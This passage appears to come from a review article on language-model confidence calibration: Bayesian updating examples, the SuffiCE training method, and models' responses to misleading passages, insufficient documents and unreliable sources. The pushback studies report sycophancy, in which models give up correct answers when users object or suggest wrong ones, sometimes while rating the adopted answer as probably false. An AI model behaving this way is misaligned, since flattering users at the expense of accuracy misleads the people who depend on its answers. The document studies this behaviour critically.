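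When a summary replaced the full record in the city game, stated confidence fell from 87.3% to 72.8% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 80.6% to 87.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that summaries remove the turn-by-turn structure that models use to judge whether they have enough evidence. Replacing a record of coin tosses with a summary also makes some models give the tosses more weight and others less.

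### Whether confidence should always rise

Suppose the clues so far point to a large French city, and a reasoner gives Paris a probability of 0.7 and ten other cities 0.03 each. The next clue is that the city is not the capital. This rules out Paris and raises the other ten to 0.1 each, so confidence in the best guess rightly falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The clue was still useful because it more than tripled the probability of the right answer.

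If the clue had been that the city is the capital, confidence would have risen to 1. The average over the two possible clues is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, slightly above the starting value. Zhang and colleagues write at one point that confidence should "typically" rise, which is more reasonable, but every fall in confidence lowers a model's tau.

Confidence in the true answer can also fall more often than it rises. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, describe a die that has a 0.1 probability of being loaded. A loaded die shows a five on one throw in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, four throws in five still show another number, which lowers the probability that it is loaded to 0.096. A five raises it to 0.118. The average probability after one throw is still slightly higher than before, at 0.1006, as it must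 be for a true hypothesis (a result I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing). But a perfect reasoner's tau over a single throw would be −1 four times out of five, and −0.6 on average.

Confidence in a wrong answer is even less regular. Hart and Rinott (2022) show in *Posterior Probabilities* that as coin tosses accumulate, a perfect reasoner's probability for a false hypothesis can rise and fall many times before eventually approaching zero, even when averaged over all possible sequences of tosses. Since a model's guesses are mostly wrong early in a dialogue and often change, there is no simple pattern that its confidence in its current guess should follow.

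This may explain why P(Sufficient) had a higher tau in all 16 combinations when Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in the correct answer at every turn, whatever the model had guessed. Tau reached 0.94 for Qwen2.5 72B in the city game. The models could therefore often detect that clues favored the right answer before they produced it themselves. Nobody could use this measure in practice, because it requires knowing the answer.

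The researchers' choice of dialogues also favors rising confidence. They kept only dialogues that ended with a correct guess and no remaining alternatives, a selection that would produce a predictable rise even in a perfect reasoner. The hinter also knows the answer and chooses clues that lead toward it, whereas laboratory tests and search results aren't chosen that way. It is therefore more reasonable to require rising confidence in these games than in most uses of a model, but a model whose confidence always rose might be ignoring evidence against its answer.

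Medical studies show that a model's confidence can rise as it receives more evidence without indicating whether its diagnosis is right. In *CardioLens* (2026), models requested heart MRI sequences over several rounds. The average confidence of Gemma 4 31B rose from 0.78 to 0.90 as the scans accumulated, but it was 0.897 for right diagnoses and 0.899 for wrong ones. InternVL3.5 38B's confidence rose from 0.81 to 0.99, with just as little difference between right and wrong diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) likewise reports that the system's confidence increased during conversations with clinic patients but was not associated with accuracy.

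In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favorable result by comparing averages. They showed models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each patient's information and correlated average confidence with accuracy across these six levels. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on three sets of cases, but only 0.23 to 0.59 for P(True) from Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1's confidence therefore rose with its accuracy, but not necessarily by the right amount. The correlation could be perfect even if a model's confidence rose only from 0.90 to 0.95 while its accuracy rose from 0.2 to 0.7.

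### Confidence that changes as much as the chance of being right

A model needs reliable confidence estimates to decide when to stop gathering evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examines wrong diagnoses that models submitted before they had enough information. Once they had enough information, the models ranked the right diagnosis first in 49–78% of these cases, depending on the model.

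Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, propose a standard that fits this purpose and doesn't require confidence to rise. They call a question together with the evidence available at some moment an evidence state. The chance of success in a state is how often the model would answer correctly if it answered then. Evidence-state calibration makes two demands on the confidence that a model has before it answers. The confidence must be calibrated against the chance of success. It must also be sensitive to evidence, so that for any two states s and t of the same problem,

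c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s)

where c is the confidence and p is the chance of success. If a misleading clue lowers the chance of success by 0.3, confidence should fall by 0.3.

Calibration alone isn't enough, as with the forecaster who gave every patient the same chance of sepsis. Suppose a model diagnoses patients correctly 20% of the time without a scan and 80% of the time with one. If half of the cases include a scan and the model always reports a confidence of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated. But it is just as confident without a scan as with one, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding whether to order a scan.

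Li, Shung and Stadie make the point precisely by splitting the squared error into two terms. For a single problem, let c̄ and p̄ be the averages of c and p over its states, and let δ be the change in confidence minus the change in the chance of success between two states. Then

average of (c − p)² = (c̄ − p̄)² + ½ × average of δ²

The last average covers all ordered pairs of states, including each state paired with itself. The formula holds because the mean square of any set of errors is the square of their mean plus their variance, and the variance is half the mean squared difference between two of them. Averaging over problems, weighting each by its number of states, gives the total error. The terms for the patients with and without a scan are as follows.

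| Confidence without the scan | Confidence with the scan | Error in the average | Error in the changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, all the error comes from ignoring the scan. In the second, confidence rises by the right amount but is 0.2 too high throughout.

No model can meet the second demand exactly for every problem, so the demand makes sense only as an average over problems that look alike. In the earlier fault test, someone without a test result should always guess "no fault", with a confidence of 0.90. For a faulty machine, that guess has zero chance of success. If the test misses the fault, the guess and its chance of success stay the same, but Bayes' rule correctly raises the confidence to 0.988. Before the test, faulty and sound machines look identical, so no confidence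 based on the evidence can match the chance of success for both.

Like the interval widths in the letter puzzle, the model's confidence is judged against its own success rather than the correct posterior. A model that can't interpret a decisive scan should therefore remain unsure after seeing it.

### Training on different sets of evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie developed a training method called SuffiCE to teach models this kind of confidence. They first build several evidence states for each problem. For a clinical case, each state combines the patient's history with a different selection from the physical examination, imaging and other tests. For questions that require three facts from three paragraphs, the states range from none of the paragraphs to all three. Irrelevant paragraphs replace the missing ones, so the model can't use the prompt's length to judge how much evidence it has.

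The model then answers ten times from each state, and the share of correct answers becomes the target for that state. Next, a separate prompt asks whether the available information is sufficient, and the model must reply A (answer now) or S (seek more information). If a and s are the model's raw scores for these two letters, its confidence is

c = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eˢ)

P(Sufficient) is also a token probability, but it judges an answer the model has already given, whereas this confidence comes before any answer. Finally, the researchers train a small set of extra weights to reduce the penalty

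−p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c)

where p̂ is the share of correct answers. For any given p̂, the penalty is lowest when c equals p̂. They prove that the squared error is at most half the amount by which the average penalty exceeds its minimum, so lowering the penalty limits both terms of the error. Training requires the correct answers, but using the trained model does not.

They tested four models on real emergency admissions (MIMIC), cases based on medical licensing questions (MedQA) and three-step questions about Wikipedia articles (MuSiQue). They measured sensitivity to evidence by correlating changes in confidence with changes in success as evidence was added. Unlike Kendall's tau, this measure doesn't reward confidence that rises by the same amount with every addition. The table shows the correlation before and after training.

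| Model | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.43 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.36 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.31 → 0.46 | 0.45 → 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.61 |

Before training, the models' confidence followed the evidence only loosely, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.45. Confidence the models stated as a number usually correlated more weakly, at only 0.10 for Qwen3.5 4B on MIMIC. Training improved the correlation in every case, though for Kimi K2.6 on MedQA the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs.

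On three-step questions, untrained models gain confidence from each relevant paragraph, even when they don't yet have enough information to answer. One such question is who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The reader needs one paragraph to identify the religion (Islam), another to identify the convert (Ali) and a third to find the arbitrator. When Qwen3.5 9B had only the first two paragraphs for such questions, its average confidence was 0.71, but it answered correctly just 6% of the time. After training, its confidence with only the first two paragraphs was 0.16 and rose only when the third was added.

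A MedQA case about a newborn with a blocked bowel shows a similar but less complete improvement. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows the blockage, but only a biopsy establishes its cause.

| Evidence | Share of correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
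| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The trained model is appropriately confident once it has the biopsy result, which settles the question. But it is still much too confident with the history alone, and its confidence hardly changes when the X-ray is added, even though the X-ray doubled the share of correct answers.

SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the untrained confidence. Much of this reduction came from correcting the overall level of confidence. For Qwen3.5 9B on MuSiQue, rescaling the untrained confidence to fit the training data, without changing how it ranked the states, achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. SuffiCE's Brier score was 5–28% lower than that of the rescaled confidence.

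Training on varied evidence accounts for part of the gain in sensitivity. After the same number of training steps on complete evidence only, Qwen3.5 9B's correlation on MuSiQue reached 0.53, compared with 0.36 before training and 0.67 with SuffiCE. On MIMIC, training on complete evidence barely changed the correlation. Predicting a model's success doesn't seem to require special access to its workings, since a trained Qwen3.8 27B predicted Kimi K2.6's success about as well as the trained Kimi did.

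The trained models still make large errors. Between two states of the same problem, the change in confidence differed from the change in success rate by an average of 0.18 to 0.29. Some of this error is unavoidable, because ten answers give only a rough success rate and patients who look alike can have different diseases. On MuSiQue, the models were poor at telling which questions they could answer among those with the same kind of evidence, with correlations of only 0.22 to 0.26.

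The researchers prepared the evidence states in advance, so the experiments don't show how well a model would do if it chose its own tests. The researchers also switched reasoning off. Since reasoning corrected much of the error in the coin and protein experiments, it might reduce the need for this training, or change the success rates that the model's confidence has to match.

The overall level of confidence also did not carry over to new kinds of cases. Qwen3.5 9B was right in 81% of MIMIC states but 50% of MedQA states. After training on MedQA, it ranked MIMIC states better than before, but its confidence on them was too low, and its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. A hospital using such a model on a new type of patient would therefore need some cases with known diagnoses to readjust the model's overall confidence.

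## Irrelevant, misleading and conflicting context

The clues in the guessing games were true, and the hinter chose them to lead toward the answer. Ordinary prompts can include search results that have nothing to do with the question, or false claims that the user insists on. If a model becomes much more certain after reading such text, it does so without good reason.

Under Bayes' rule, irrelevant text should leave every probability unchanged, because it is equally likely whichever answer is true. Suppose instead that a source answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. If it says "yes", the odds of "yes" should rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A reasoner who started at 0.5 should move to 0.6, which lowers the entropy only from 1 bit to 0.97 bits. A reasoner who was 80% sure of "no" before the source answered should still be 73% sure of it.

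If a reasoner starts at a probability of 0.5 and a source that is right 60% of the time says "yes", a second source of the same quality that says "no" cancels out the first and returns her to 0.5. If the second source is right 90% of the time, she should give "no" a probability of 0.86. With a credal set, conflicting evidence can also widen the interval. Raising a probability from 0.5 to above 0.9 takes six agreeing sources that are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors. Six websites that copied the same press release count as one source because their errors aren't independent.

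A source's reliability also limits how much others can learn from its evidence. According to *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a report that is truthful with probability q can raise the log odds by at most log[q/(1 − q)], which is zero at q = 0.5, even if the reporter saw decisive evidence.

### Passages that mislead

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions with no passage, a correct passage or a false passage. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the false passages for 3,000 questions. The models answered each question 15 times under each condition. The share of right answers to a question was usually close to 100% with a correct passage and close to zero with a false one. With no passage, it varied widely.

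The researchers then looked at questions where adding a passage changed a model's answers from mostly wrong (less than 40% correct) to mostly correct (more than 60%), or the reverse. When a correct passage improved the answers, the models' measured uncertainty fell. When a false passage made them worse, uncertainty stayed low or fell further, even though the passage contradicted the answers the models gave without it. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, showed less of this false certainty.

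The effect on the answers is clear, but the effect on uncertainty is harder to interpret. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passage, so low uncertainty could correctly reflect what the passage said without showing that the model treated it as true. The comparison also left out questions on which a false passage led the model to give varying answers, where uncertainty was most likely to rise.

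The uncertainty measure is also flawed, because it can fall without the model's predictions becoming more concentrated. It is K/Σ(aₖ + 1), where the aₖ are the model's K highest raw scores for the next token. Adding the same amount to every raw score lowers this measure but doesn't change any token's probability. If the ten highest scores average 20, adding 10 to every score lowers the measure from 0.048 to 0.032.

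Manchingal and colleagues saw the opposite in the experiment described earlier, where a wrong passage made their system commit to far fewer answers. The difference may lie in the passages, since one written to support a false answer supplies the model with a specific answer, unlike one that merely fails to answer the question.

### The change in entropy

Comparing a model's answers with and without a passage shows how much the passage affected it. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, sample ten answers each way, group them by meaning and calculate

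ΔH = H(answers without the passage) − H(answers with the passage)

A large positive value means the passage made the answers more alike, whether the passage was true or false. A value near zero is ambiguous, as these invented cases show. The last column gives the entropy of the two sets of answers combined.

| Case | Without the passage (bits) | With the passage (bits) | ΔH | Combined (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
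| The model already knew the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model couldn't use the passage | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The passage replaced one unanimous answer with another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The passage settled the question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.55 |

Yuan and colleagues give examples of the first two cases. A model can answer that Southern California touches the Pacific without a passage. When they asked what the Normans exported, a model's answers still varied among armor, horses and knights, even though the passage contained the phrase "fighting horsemen". To tell such cases apart, they also measure how much all the answers differ in meaning, and train a small network to combine this with ΔH. For Llama 3 8B, adding the second measure raised the AUROC from 0.867 to 0.892 on conversational questions and from 0.763 to 0.957 on educational ones.

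They kept only questions that the passage could answer, so the results don't show how well the method handles false passages. In the third case, the method would probably give low confidence because the two sets of answers disagree. That is helpful if the passage is false, but the answers would disagree in the same way if the passage corrected an outdated belief.

### Documents that do not contain the answer

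*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. A sufficient context can still be false, since the definition doesn't refer to the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly in 93% of 115 difficult cases, so the researchers used it to sort the questions in three datasets by whether their context was sufficient.

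When the documents were insufficient, leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time, through prior knowledge, inference or luck. Otherwise, they generally answered wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that require several facts. Adding documents also reduced the share of questions on which the models abstained, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

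Part of this fall is appropriate, because some of the documents did contain the answer. But the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in one dataset, MuSiQue. If Gemini abstained about as often there as it did overall, it must have answered many questions without enough information. Refusing to answer whenever the documents are insufficient would lose the correct answers that models sometimes give in those cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised accuracy by 2–10% on the questions it answered.

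In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured models' stated confidence when a passage with the right answer appeared alone or alongside two unhelpful ones. Adding irrelevant passages, or passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, raised average confidence in both models tested this way. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer left average confidence about the same but made confidence a much worse guide to accuracy.

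If both false passages support the same answer, a reader with no reason to trust one passage over another should lean toward that answer. The models' main mistake was therefore staying as confident as if all the passages agreed, rather than choosing the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues propose that a model should ignore irrelevant passages, and should fall back on its own knowledge when no passage helps or when passages conflict. The rule for irrelevant passages matches the ideal. The rule for conflicts is right only when the passages cancel out, because a reliable source should still outweigh an unreliable one. The researchers trained four small models on about 2,000 examples of reasoning that followed these rules, which lowered the average calibration error from 0.41 to 0.30. Putting the rules in the prompt without this training lowered it to 0.35.

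### Users who push back

A user's disagreement with an answer is also evidence, but its value depends on how often such users are right. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and then sent them messages using various persuasive strategies. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in each answer. Llama 3.1 8B became overconfident, which raised its calibration error by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

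*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the user's objection from the answer the user suggested. The table shows how Qwen2.5 7B responded on 200 trivia questions, 119 of which it had initially answered correctly.

| User's message | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Objects without suggesting an answer | 71 | 12 |
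| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 15 | 65 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |

(Most of the 15 right answers apparently lost after an objection with the correct answer were marking errors.)

The model adopted true and false suggestions alike, and a bare objection made it abandon 60% of its right answers. If the model's answers and the user's objections are each right about 60% of the time, an objection should reduce the model's confidence in its answer to about 50%, but it gives no reason to prefer any particular alternative.

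Tran also gave four models a single sentence retrieved by search after they had answered a question wrongly twice. A sentence containing the correct answer fixed 67–76% of these errors, while one without it fixed only 2–12%. Sentences without the answer also turned 22–70% of previously right answers into wrong ones, depending on the model.

Whether a model's confidence falls when a user persuades it of a wrong answer depends on how confidence is measured. After objections that suggested a wrong answer, the token probabilities of Qwen's answers rose slightly on average. But when Qwen had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its P(True) fell by an average of 0.85, which means it adopted the user's answer while still rating it as probably false.

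The two studies differ on how persuasion affects the calibration of P(True). Tran found that its calibration error barely changed, going from 0.22 to 0.20. Zhang and colleagues used the same model and source of questions and found that the error rose from 0.31 to 0.38. The studies used different persuasive messages, which may explain the difference.

Giving way to a user can be reasonable if the model was unsure to begin with. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied. After each model then chose an answer, they suggested a different one, which was always wrong. In 27 of 28 combinations of model and subject, models switched more often on questions where their earlier answers had varied. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 29.9% of the time when its earlier answers had varied and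 13.9% when they had all been the same. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics, the figures were 77.2% and 7.0%.

The researchers call switching after unanimous answers "pure sycophancy", meaning that the model changes its answer only to please the user. That claim is too strong, because a model can repeat a wrong answer a hundred times and would then be right to take an objection seriously. But Bayes' rule does predict the link between switching and uncertainty, since weak evidence can change the leading answer only when the alternatives are close to it in probability.

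### Whether models discount unreliable sources

Models give some weight to a source's reliability, but most give it too little, and some follow sources that the prompt describes as worthless. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was the answer. The professor's suggestion had the largest effect, while the friend's and the dog's had smaller effects of nearly the same size.

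The models' responses had the mathematical form of a Bayesian update. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Its suggestion should multiply the odds of that option by

r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r)

and leave the relative odds of the other three unchanged. The factor is the same whatever the model believed beforehand. For a source that is right 60% of the time, it is 4.5. In the experiments, a suggestion likewise raised the log odds of the suggested option by an amount that, on average, hardly depended on its initial probability, and the other options mostly kept their relative odds.

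However, the models updated by the wrong amount. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its suggestion should leave the option's probability unchanged, and a suggestion from a source that is never right should reduce that probability to zero. In the two models tested with stated accuracies, suggestions from both kinds of source made the suggested option substantially more likely. The models could lower an option's probability when told outright that it was not the answer, but they failed to draw the same conclusion from a source's record. Explicit warnings not to trust a source reduced its influence but did not remove it.

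Training may be one cause. The researchers rewarded a small artificial network equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, though it still responded more strongly to the informative one.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The models chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from another model with a stated accuracy of 50–100%. If a model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time, agreement should raise its confidence to 90%, and disagreement should lower it to 63%. Disagreement should therefore have the larger effect, but the models reacted to it even more strongly than the ideal reasoner would. They also kept their first answer more often when they could see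 it. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

The coin experiments by Li and colleagues provide better evidence of discounting. Before any new tosses, Qwen3 32B's estimate of the chance of heads moved by 99% of the change reported by a reliable source and 82% of the change reported by an unreliable one. After sixteen tosses, these figures fell to 83% and 45%. Gemma 3 27B's estimate initially moved by the full reported change for both sources, but after the tosses it moved by 88% for the reliable source and 74% for the unreliable one.

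These studies differ in both models and tasks, so they don't show whether larger models are better at discounting worthless sources. The two models that followed such sources have only about 2 billion parameters. The commercial models that Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and o1-preview, are more than two years old.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgment of it. In the experiments with stated accuracies, the prompt gave each source's reliability, so a model only had to use it. With ordinary documents, a model must also work out how reliable each source is.
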